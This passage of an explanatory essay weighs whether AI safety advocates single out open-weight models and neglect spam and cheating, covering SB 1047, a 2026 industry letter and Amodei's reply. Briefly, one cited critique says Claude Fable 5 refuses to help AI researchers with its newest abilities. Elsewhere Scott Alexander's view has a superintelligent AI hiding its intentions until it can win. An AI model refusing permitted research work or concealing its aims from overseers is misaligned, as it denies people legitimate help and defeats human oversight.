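So the reply that "nobody wants to ban the models you use" was false when 1a3orn objected to it in January 2024. But several of these proposals would have restricted closed models too. The Center for AI Safety's threshold of 10^23 operations applied to any system above it, and campaigners for a pause want to stop large training runs no matter who owns the resulting model. Such rules may hurt open developers more without targeting them.

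Others complain that the field pays too little attention to open models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, an essay on a forum popular with safety researchers, argues that safeguards like those Amodei relies on for Claude offer almost no protection once people can fine-tune a model themselves. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* criticizes the field's best-known forecast because it has the public getting superintelligent AI in 2028 but doesn't mention what people are doing with open models by then. Neither essay would make much sense if the field were fixated on open models.

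Stephen Casper is one safety researcher who concentrates on open models. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from November 2025, he said that taking AI safety seriously means taking the risks of open models seriously. His main example was fake sexual images, including images of children. Offenders prefer to make these with open models, which run offline, where nobody can moderate them. Casper focuses on open models partly because of a harm that is already common and depends on public weights, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the charge of selective concern were true.

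### California's SB 1047

California came closest to turning advocates' proposals into law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. It covered any model, open or closed, that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The computing threshold was a thousand times the one the center had suggested before. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it based its rules on a model's size and cost rather than on how people used it.

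Early drafts of the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. OpenAI could have done that by switching off its servers, but Meta could not have switched off copies of Llama on other people's computers. Legislators amended the bill so that the requirement covered only copies the developer controlled.

Andrew Ng thought the bill would still hurt open developers. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a bomb, and objected to holding its maker responsible for what other people build. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he warned that a new state agency could charge developers fees and change the threshold at which it oversaw fine-tuning. Small teams with no revenue might then have to hire auditors. Legislators dropped the agency in August, so the second criticism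 does not apply to the bill that Newsom vetoed.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research company Answer.AI, made a more general objection in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). He distinguished releasing a model (publishing its weights) from deploying it (using it in a product or service). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly deployed models without releasing them, so a law about release would hardly affect them. Howard wanted legislators to regulate only deployment. Such a law would work well for a bank or hospital that builds a service on an open model. It would do little to stop someone who runs a model on a laptop to commit a crime, because that person is the deployer and already intends to break the law.

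Meta opposed SB 1047, and so did OpenAI and Google, two of the largest sellers of closed models. Opposition from those two is evidence against the claim that the bill was a scheme to protect closed models. It isn't proof, because a company may oppose a rule that hurts it even if the rule hurts its rivals more.

### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models and cost far less to use. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, threatened to sanction companies that had stolen from American ones. He was referring to distillation, and officials suspected that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Masnick, in Techdirt (2026), doubted this because Fable 5 had been available for such a short time.

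On July 24 a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft answered with a public letter in favor of open models. The signatories included 235 companies, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories argued that open models increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They also argued that open models are important for safety, because closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and a society that depends on a few of them has "a small number of single points of failure". They defended distillation as a common technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft. As Shepard (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, the letter never mentioned China or Moonshot, although Kimi K3 had appeared only a week earlier.

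The US government had already restricted some models by then, all of them closed. In June it acted against Anthropic's products, and Fable 5 was unavailable for a time. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that export controls covered Anthropic's most capable models while other companies' models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary tests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, pointed out that Anthropic had made much the same argument in June that the letter's signatories made in July.

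### Amodei's statement

In his response, which Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei described two fears. The greater one was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He thought publishing a model's weights made no difference to this danger, since the worst model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His second fear was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that pursue the wrong goals. He thought open models could be riskier in this respect, because their developers have so little control over them.

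Amodei rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese models, since those companies are unlikely to be planning attacks. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt. He acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to them.

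He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, he argued, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions, but testing what a model can do cannot establish whether attackers or defenders will make better use of it.

Masnick replied that Amodei opposed a ban on open models while asking for a ban on whatever makes them good. He argued that if mandatory tests catch dangerous abilities, they do so no matter how a model acquired them, so a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and only hurt cheaper competitors. He was also wary of the tests, because only the largest companies might be able to afford the paperwork.

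The point about distillation is right as far as misuse is concerned. But Amodei proposed the crackdown mainly to slow down the Chinese state, and a test before public release would do nothing about a model that China kept for its army. Anthropic can therefore defend the policy as a matter of military rivalry without contradicting itself, but it cannot easily present the policy as protection against misuse. The exemption for less capable models only partly answers the concern about the cost of testing, because it protects a university that publishes a small model but not a startup trying to publish one of the best.

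Xe Iaso, a programmer and blogger, wrote in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026) that advocating "what amounts to a ban" is advocating a ban. Amodei did not say what would happen to an open model that failed his tests, so it is unclear whether they amount to a ban.

### Concern about China

The loudest calls for restrictions in 2026 came from people complaining about China. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, objected to distillation as theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Bessent also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, although the administration had not yet written detailed standards for either.

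Masnick found the arguments nearly identical to those American politicians used against TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. Not everyone in the administration opposed open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, publicly championed them while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

Some people who care about safety want the United States to publish more open models. Hedlin argues that developing safer open models should be a national priority, because the rest of the world will otherwise build on Chinese ones. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right points. Controls on chips, for instance, take effect before there are any weights to publish.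 An export rule covering only the finished weights would come too late, since by then anybody can have a copy.

Critics who point to the events of July 2026 as evidence that safety advocates are obsessed with open models are therefore mostly citing the views of Treasury and trade officials. Those officials never claimed that their purpose was to prevent AI harm in general, so their silence about spam is not inconsistent.

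### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, and warned that closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture.

Anthropic does have something to gain. Axios notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that cheap open models could reduce their profits. Both had also been warning policymakers about powerful open models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) criticizes Anthropic because its model Claude Fable 5 refuses to use its newest abilities to help AI researchers, and says Anthropic is using safety arguments to hinder competitors.

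Amodei, however, spoke out against a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly. He admitted that it would have removed the company's cheapest competition from the American market. Anthropic also backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that failed to comply, while OpenAI endorsed a milder version. Neither of Anthropic's positions proves that it is sincere, because a company its size can afford tests that would ruin a small one, and it could have opposed the ban simply because it expected a ban to be unpopular. But its record fits a sincere belief in testing at least as well as it fits a plan to get rid of open models.

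Companies that support open models have financial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models. According to a press report that Techdirt quotes, executives built the case for open models through private texts and calls, partly because their companies made such models or supplied hardware to people who used them. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. If a financial interest is enough to discredit Amodei's argument, it also discredits the industry letter, but this objection doesn't apply to a nonprofit with no model to sell.

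### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

In August 2026, Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten why he was neutral on open models. He had noticed that their supporters suspected people like him. He sees real value in open models, which are the only kind a user can truly own and which he thinks could help ordinary people stay independent of a few companies. He doubts that open release can last, but he would rather let that become clear by itself than spend effort on a ban.

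His argument assumes that governments are reluctant to prepare for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, once the first damage is visible. He therefore thinks advocates should save their influence for dangers where the first damage would come too late for governments to respond. A takeover by superintelligent AI is one of these, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He doesn't include hacking, because if criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, the public will panic and the government will ban the models long before the internet collapses.

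Alexander finds bioterrorism scarier but applies the same reasoning to it. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier. He thinks an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one would be enough to bring on a crackdown.

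Alexander admits that there may be no small attack in between, because bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly. If attacks happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is *e* to the power −*rt*. Suppose there is one attack every two years, and AI needs two years to go from doubling the death toll to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no warning is then about 37%. If AI needs only six months, the chance is 78%. He expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which helps his case. With one attack a year and the same two years, the chance falls to 14%. That is still high for a danger of this size, so his argument is much stronger for hacking than for biology.

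Alexander is also fairly relaxed about open models escaping human control. The best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones, so if companies learn to make closed models safe, they will have half a year to prepare for an open model that isn't. He says nobody yet knows how to make them safe, though. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's original plan to share its work, because he then imagined AI as an algorithm that anyone could run and improve. Now that progress takes enormous computing power, people who download a model can use it but cannot easily build a better one.

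Events in the autumn partly tested his prediction about hacking. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws when, in his view, the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. By early December, the United States had not banned open models in response. The test is only partial because the flaws were disclosed, which doesn't mean anyone used them to break in, and many of the people looking for flaws were trying to fix them. A government that acts only after a disaster may also need to know that an open model caused it, which investigators can seldom determine.

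Alexander's claim that most safety groups are neutral is one well-connected writer's impression. He invited readers to tell him of exceptions, and Casper's work suggests there are some. But advocates' requests in 2026 largely support his claim. On July 28, the day after Amodei's statement appeared, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a letter in which, Willison reports, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. A slowdown in that research would first affect the companies that are furthest ahead, most of which sell closed models.

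danielms made the same choice of target explicit in November. The danger in that essay is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can contain them. Current open models cannot do this, the argument goes, because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work alone for long enough. Smaller companies could not use them for it either, since research on this scale needs vast amounts of computing power. The models that leading companies keep for internal use are well ahead, and probably pulling further away. danielms therefore points to a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development, and thinks a ban on open models might even be counterproductive. The author's job gives a reason to want this to be true, but the case for looking first at the most advanced models does not depend on who makes it.

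### Equal rules and unequal burdens

A rule worded the same way for all models can still be much harder on open ones. Liability for modified copies is an example. Suppose two companies train identical models, and a law makes each company pay for any catastrophic damage people do with its model or an altered version. One company keeps its weights private. Its customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, where it can check what they are training the model to do and close their accounts. The other company publishes its weights, so it cannot see how people alter or use its model.

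In a hypothetical case, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses a model without safeguards to do $1 billion of damage, the open company's expected bill is $1 million a year. If the closed company's safeguards stop 95% of attempts, its expected bill is $50,000 a year. It can also retire the model after two years, which limits the total to $100,000. If people keep misusing copies of the open model at the same rate for ten years, the open company's total is $10 million, a hundred times as much. The open company may also have earned nothing from the downloads.

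SB 1047 would have created a milder form of this problem. A model's original developer would have remained responsible for a modified copy unless someone spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment). Fine-tuning a model of 400 billion parameters on ten million tokens would therefore take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of that threshold. If a criminal removed a model's safeguards, the original developer would almost always have remained responsible for the modified copy. The bill required only reasonable care, so a developer would not have been liable merely because someone did damage with the model. But if users are known to be able to remove safeguards, it is hard to say what reasonable care would be for a dangerous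 model, other than not publishing it.

Mandatory testing raises the same difficulty. A closed model that can write working exploits might pass if the company's filters reliably block requests for them. An open model with the same abilities might fail, because testers have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards, as people easily did with GLM-5.3. Alexander noticed this in Amodei's statement, which supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" when the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei has not asked for a ban on open models as a category, but his tests could still prevent anyone from publishing the best ones.

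Advocates can reply that the rule is harder on open developers because they have less control over how their models are used. In the example, publishing the weights causes a hundred times as much expected damage, so a law that charged both companies the same would subsidize the more dangerous choice. Similarly, a rule that laboratories must account for their virus samples is harder on a laboratory that mails samples to strangers. The hackathon researchers proposed compulsory insurance on similar grounds. If the risk from a model is small, insurers should charge little to cover it, and the developer can publish. Open developers may also be able to meet the rule by making their models safer. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and Amodei mentions research on training models in separate modules that might also help.

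1a3orn was not convinced by the insurance proposal. If the government had required such insurance for open-source software in 1995, 1a3orn thought, people would have published almost none of it, and the same rule for AI would amount to a ban. This objection is worth taking seriously because a company that gives a model away would pay for all the damage but collect almost none of the benefit, which goes to the researchers and small businesses that use the model for free. It would therefore hold back even some models that do more good than harm. A closed company recovers part of the benefit through its prices.

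The reply about control is also weaker once similar open models are available. If a criminal could have used Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead, an American company that publishes an equally capable model adds almost no danger, yet in the example it would still owe the full $1 billion. An American court would find it much harder to collect from Moonshot. The rule could then stop American companies from publishing while Chinese ones carried on, without making people any safer from misuse.

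Lawmakers can reduce the unfairness by counting only the harm that a model adds. SB 1047 partly did this by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to 1a3orn's first test. But "elsewhere" did not include other models covered by the bill, so a developer could not have defended itself by pointing out that a rival had already published an equally capable model.

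## Have safety advocates ignored everyday harms?

Safety groups have campaigned against several harms that AI already causes, especially sexual deepfakes and chatbots that endanger children. They have done very little about bulk spam or student cheating. The critics' third premise is therefore false for present harms in general, but nearly true for spam and cheating, the two examples they usually give. Much of the evidence comes from the groups' own websites. The groups have an interest in exaggerating their influence, but no obvious reason to hide a campaign against spam.

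### Deepfakes

ControlAI, a group now best known for opposing superintelligent AI, campaigned from December 2023 to June 2024 for a ban on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voice recordings of real people, made with AI. In *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), ControlAI asked governments to make creating and spreading deepfakes a crime, let victims sue, and hold AI developers liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 British legislators publicly backed the policy, and the group drafted bills for Britain and the United States. In April 2024 the British government announced that it would make creating sexual deepfakes a crime. ControlAI includes the announcement in its press list, but that doesn't prove the campaign caused it.

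The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had called for the 2023 pause, started a joint campaign against deepfakes in February 2024 with ControlAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and others. The campaign's main aim is to hold developers accountable, according to FLI's *Combatting Deepfakes*. An open letter that month made similar demands and drew more than 850 signatures, Bloomberg Government reported in *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024).

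The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024) then went through the deepfake bills in Congress one by one, and most of its suggested changes would have extended liability to developers. The NO FAKES Act, for example, would have let people sue over digital copies of themselves made without consent. FLI wanted it to cover anyone who offers the public an AI system that can make such copies "without extraordinary effort". FLI also funded a database of political deepfakes at Purdue University. FLI does not credit its campaign with any law.

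Two American groups achieved more. Encode, which has ten staff, lobbies for laws on the most advanced AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) works on both present harms and dangers from future AI. In December 2024 they organized a letter urging the House of Representatives to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act. Axios (2024) counted 27 signatory groups, while Encode claimed more than 30. Encode argued in Tech Policy Press that state laws left many victims without a remedy, partly because the abuser often lives in another state. ARI collected thousands of signatures and arranged hundreds of calls from voters to House members.

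President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025. It covers people who share sexual deepfakes and the platforms that carry them, but not developers, whom FLI and ControlAI had wanted to hold liable. Encode does not list the DEFIANCE Act among its wins. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Advocacy with an Impact* says the group's advocacy "ensured" that the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed. That is hard to verify, because the Senate had already approved both bills once before the groups sent their letter. The two groups probably helped a bill that was already popular. Brookings suggests that the law moved faster than other proposals because the harm was visible, upsetting and easy to explain.

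The liability that ControlAI and FLI proposed for deepfakes would have applied equally to closed products such as Grok. A critic might still say that deepfakes are a convenient cause for people who already distrust open models. Sexual deepfakes are one of the few common harms that depend heavily on public weights, and ControlAI wanted developers to show that users could not easily get around their safeguards, which no developer of an open image model could promise. In an article titled "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe", FLI also connected deepfakes to its usual concerns.

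### Chatbots and children

Hostility to open models doesn't explain the groups' work on chatbots, because most of those chatbots are commercial services that companies run themselves. One is Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In a statement published with Encode's *Petition Urging House to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes*, Adam Billen of Encode said that Character.AI needed to do more than post disclaimers, since 60% of its users were under 24.

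Garcia later supported Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI regulation on which FLI said it could spend up to $8 million. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) describes the campaign's themes as jobs, families and children, and says it would begin in five states. In March 2026, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with FLI on a training course for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which FLI promoted, demands that companies test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs.

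ARI has made more detailed requests. It endorsed the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that would give parents more control over their children's use of chatbots and restrict risky design features. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said in a statement collected by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that chatbots designed for children should not exploit their behavior or data. In June 2026 ARI published a report arguing that existing safeguards rely too much on age limits and parental controls. MacKenzie explains in *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST* that ARI wanted federal agencies to develop standard tests of how safely the models themselves behave with minors. A month earlier, ARI had proposed that chatbots should not present themselves as people to minors by default. These requests show what ARI works on, but not yet any results.

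Some of this work may be meant to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not moved the public to sustained action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned with AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the foundation found the public ranks existential risk (the danger of extinction or a similar catastrophe) below job losses and harm to relationships.

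A campaign can protect children even if its organizers chose the subject to win support for broader regulation, so that motive does not support the claim that advocates do nothing about present harms. It might make their commitment less durable, though. ControlAI's deepfake campaign lasted about half a year, and its main campaign since March 2025 has been about superintelligence. Popularity alone cannot explain advocates' silence about spam, since 88% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats supported a bill against AI robocalls in a survey reported by AARP, an organization for older Americans.

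### Spam, cheating and copied books

Encode's list of recent wins covers three state laws on advanced models, the use of AI in nuclear weapons, OpenAI's corporate structure and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but not spam or plagiarism. A list of wins leaves out failed campaigns, but a major effort against either would probably be mentioned somewhere on these groups' websites. ControlAI's proposals covered deepfake fraud, such as calls in a cloned voice, but not ordinary spam.

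Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) comes closest to working on spam. It names AI scams as a focus, and its *Our Priorities* recommends that automated systems disclose what they are when they impersonate people. That could help someone who receives a fraudulent message from a chatbot, although criminals are unlikely to obey the rule. It would do nothing about junk web pages, which do not pretend to be a particular person. ARI also wants writers and artists to have an easy way to keep their work out of training data. This addresses the complaint that developers plagiarize books, but not the complaint that students pass off chatbot text as their own. ARI's list of policies does not include cheating or floods of low-quality content.

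FLI has supported measures that might indirectly help against spam and cheating. One bill it reviewed, the AI Labeling Act, would have required a notice on AI-generated text as well as on images and sound, and FLI praised its requirement to name the tool that made the content. FLI suggested that another bill, the AI Disclosure Act, should require developers to embed the model's name, version and developer, and the time of creation, in every output. This information would help a teacher if it survived when a student copied an essay into a new document. But FLI wanted it to trace deepfakes to their makers, and warned that people could easily strip a simple disclaimer from images, video and sound.

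The clearest exception is a researcher rather than a campaign group. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. There he developed the theory of a text watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a reader would not notice but a program could detect. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson described making AI output detectable as one of the most immediate technical problems, in order to discourage academic cheating, propaganda and spam. He later wrote in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the watermark was probably his best-known work in AI safety. Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) reports that a method Google published in October 2024 built on his idea.

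Aaronson's work on watermarking shows that at least one person in AI safety cares about cheating. He did this work at a company that sells a closed model and could watermark every user's text. But it was one researcher's project rather than a political campaign. Although FLI has asked for watermarks and labels in general, none of these groups seems to have pressed companies to watermark text to help teachers or editors.

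### How researchers divide the work

Campaign groups are a small part of AI safety, and most people in the field do research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed what that research is about in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from 11 influential papers. This produced 2,783 papers, of which they kept 383 after reading.

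Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was "noise and outliers", the danger that a system fails when its input is unusual or corrupted. The least common was undesirable behavior by AI systems, which includes the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that the field is much broader than its reputation suggests, and that safety research has long dealt with problems in systems people already use.

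This is good evidence that not everyone who studies AI safety studies extinction, but weaker evidence about the people critics accuse. An engineer who writes about making a camera "robust" to dirty road signs is not necessarily campaigning for limits on open models. The review also excluded forums such as LessWrong, where many people worried about existential risk publish, and most research that had not been peer-reviewed. Its search ended on November 1, 2023, so it missed most of the work prompted by ChatGPT.

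None of the eight types is spam or cheating, but the review could easily have missed papers on them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh rejected papers whose contribution was specific to one application and offered no broader lesson for AI safety. They would probably have rejected a study of essay cheating in secondary schools.

The answer also depends on the definition of AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define it as exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems, and argues against drawing so sharp a boundary. Under the narrow definition, a researcher who starts working on spam no longer counts as working on AI safety, so the field ignores spam by definition.

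Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how much safety researchers collaborate with researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as biased decisions. They filtered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and had a language model remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. Of these, 44.6% had only safety keywords, 45.9% had only ethics keywords, and 9.5% had both.

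They then linked co-authors in a network of 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1% of the links were within one field. The proportion was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. Both are lower than the overall figure because a link between the fields is counted in both groups but only once overall. Out of 100 links, these percentages imply about 47 between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between the fields. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 49 would have been between the fields.

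The two fields are clearly separate, but the headline figure makes them look more separate than they are. About half of the 4,564 authors (51%) used keywords from both fields in their papers. The percentages fit together exactly if every link is within safety, within ethics or between the two, which leaves no category for these authors. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem either to have excluded them from the calculation or to have assigned each of them to one field.

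Roytburg and Miller's finding that the connection between AI safety and AI ethics research depends on a few people also needs qualifying. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is a feature of co-authorship generally. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs from opposite fields were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with an expected 21.5%.

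The labels are also disputable. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared its classification of 4,317 papers with that in a later version of Roytburg and Miller's study. The two classifications matched for 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics, but only 27.3% of those they had labelled safety. *Whose Safety?* put most of the remaining "safety" papers under reliability or general machine learning. So the gap that Roytburg and Miller measured is partly between people who study fairness and people who make software dependable, not only between critics of present harms and people who fear catastrophe.

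Even an accurate measurement of this gap would reveal little about attention to spam or plagiarism, because Roytburg and Miller define AI ethics as mainly about fairness, accountability and transparency. Every safety researcher could work with a co-author in AI ethics on topics such as biased hiring software and still publish nothing on spam or plagiarism.

Funding for campaign groups crosses the divide more often. Encode's donors include FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and ARI's include Open Philanthropy, all three associated with concern about extreme risks. ARI also has money from the Omidyar Network, and its sister organization has some from the Packard Foundation. Funders concerned with catastrophes have therefore helped pay for work on deepfakes and children's chatbots, although the donor lists do not show how much of the money went to it. FLI's stated mission is still to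 steer technology away from "extreme, large-scale risks".

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics complained in 2023 that fears of extinction distract from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

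In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short opening passages, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

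The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised the rating of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the third, the increase was 0.12 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

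One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). The third experiment should have been better at detecting such an effect, because it was larger and each person rated every statement rather than one from each category. The difference there was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

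This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about misinformation or job losses. It does not settle whether years of such coverage would, and the experiments did not specifically measure concern about spam or cheating. Nor does it show whether politicians neglect present harms. A reader can rate every danger as serious, but a legislative committee has limited time for hearings. If it has ten days and spends three on superintelligence, it has seven left for everything else, even if its members worry about fraud as much as ever.

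Evidence about institutions is less direct. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that discussing existential risk distracts from immediate concerns, because attention to those concerns has not fallen and has sometimes risen along with that discussion. At least 47 American states had passed laws on deepfakes by July 2025, according to Brookings. Funders also continued to support work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million in August 2023, a few months after the statement on AI extinction risk, up from $0.57 million in 2021.

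But attention to present harms might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention have been diverted. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Studying this would require records of how committees, agencies and foundations used their time and money before and after 2023, preferably compared with similar bodies that never took up existential risk.

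Spam may also be losing attention to deepfakes rather than to extinction risk. Brookings attributes the success of the TAKE IT DOWN Act to its subject being upsetting and easy to explain. By that reasoning, legislators might pass over junk articles because few people can describe how one has harmed them.

### Who already deals with spam and cheating?

Safety advocates can reply that they leave spam and plagiarism to those better placed to handle them. Email companies filter spam, publishers screen submissions, and universities set exams and investigate misconduct. Consumer groups have long worked on fraud. Winters (2026) testified that the Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April 2026 over scam advertisements on Facebook. The testimony put the cost of scams to Americans in 2024 at $119 billion or more, including scams that didn't use AI. AARP endorsed the robocall bill in both houses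 of Congress, and Consumer Reports backs another bill that would make online platforms verify advertisers' identities.

This division of work makes sense if each group does what it is best at. Encode's ten employees know the law on advanced AI models and would have to learn telephone regulation to be useful on robocalls. Also, few other organizations could take over Encode's current work if it stopped.

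The reply assumes that the other institutions are coping, but the consumer advocates deny this. Winters (2025) told a congressional committee that AI was making fraudulent calls and texts easier to produce and more effective, that companies responsible for much of the problem had avoided accountability, and that federal agencies could do much more. Critics can add that members of Congress have time for a limited number of lobbyists, so a group that persuades them to spend a month on advanced models takes time that another group might have used to lobby on scams. ARI's account of its own successes supports the view that advocacy affects what Congress does.

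Advocates compete for influence, but their work can also help consumer groups. ARI and Encode helped defeat a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate struck from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. ARI thinks the proposal would probably have passed without the work of groups like itself. That is hard to judge from the final vote, because many senators may have changed sides once the outcome was clear. The vote left states free to pass laws on AI scams or on chatbots in schools, which also benefited consumer groups.

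The division of labor works better for spam than for cheating. Organizations that fight spam have money, experienced lobbyists and, in the case of email companies, direct control over what reaches an inbox. Schools and universities can change their exams, but they have little power to make OpenAI or Google watermark essays or let teachers check where a text came from. In a Pew survey from February 2026, reported by Fortune (2026), 60% of American teenagers said students at their school used chatbots to cheat "very often" or "somewhat often". Advocates who already negotiate with AI companies and write bills about their products could help schools press for these changes, but so far they have mostly not tried.

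## Do everyday harms deserve equal policy attention?

Lawmakers and campaigners get the most from their effort when they choose measures that prevent a lot of harm for the resources they take. Frequency or severity alone therefore can't settle how to divide attention between spam, cheating and engineered pandemics. A good measure against spam can be a better choice than a badly enforced limit on open models, even though one pandemic could do more than a thousand times as much damage as a year of spam. The comparison depends on a few numbers, and the most important, the chance that an open model will help someone cause a pandemic, is little better than a guess.

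### Severity, irreversibility and neglect

Advocates who put catastrophes first can argue that an engineered virus could kill millions of people, while spam takes a little time and money from almost everyone. But spam arrives every day and the virus may never exist, so a fair comparison has to multiply the damage a catastrophe would do by its probability.

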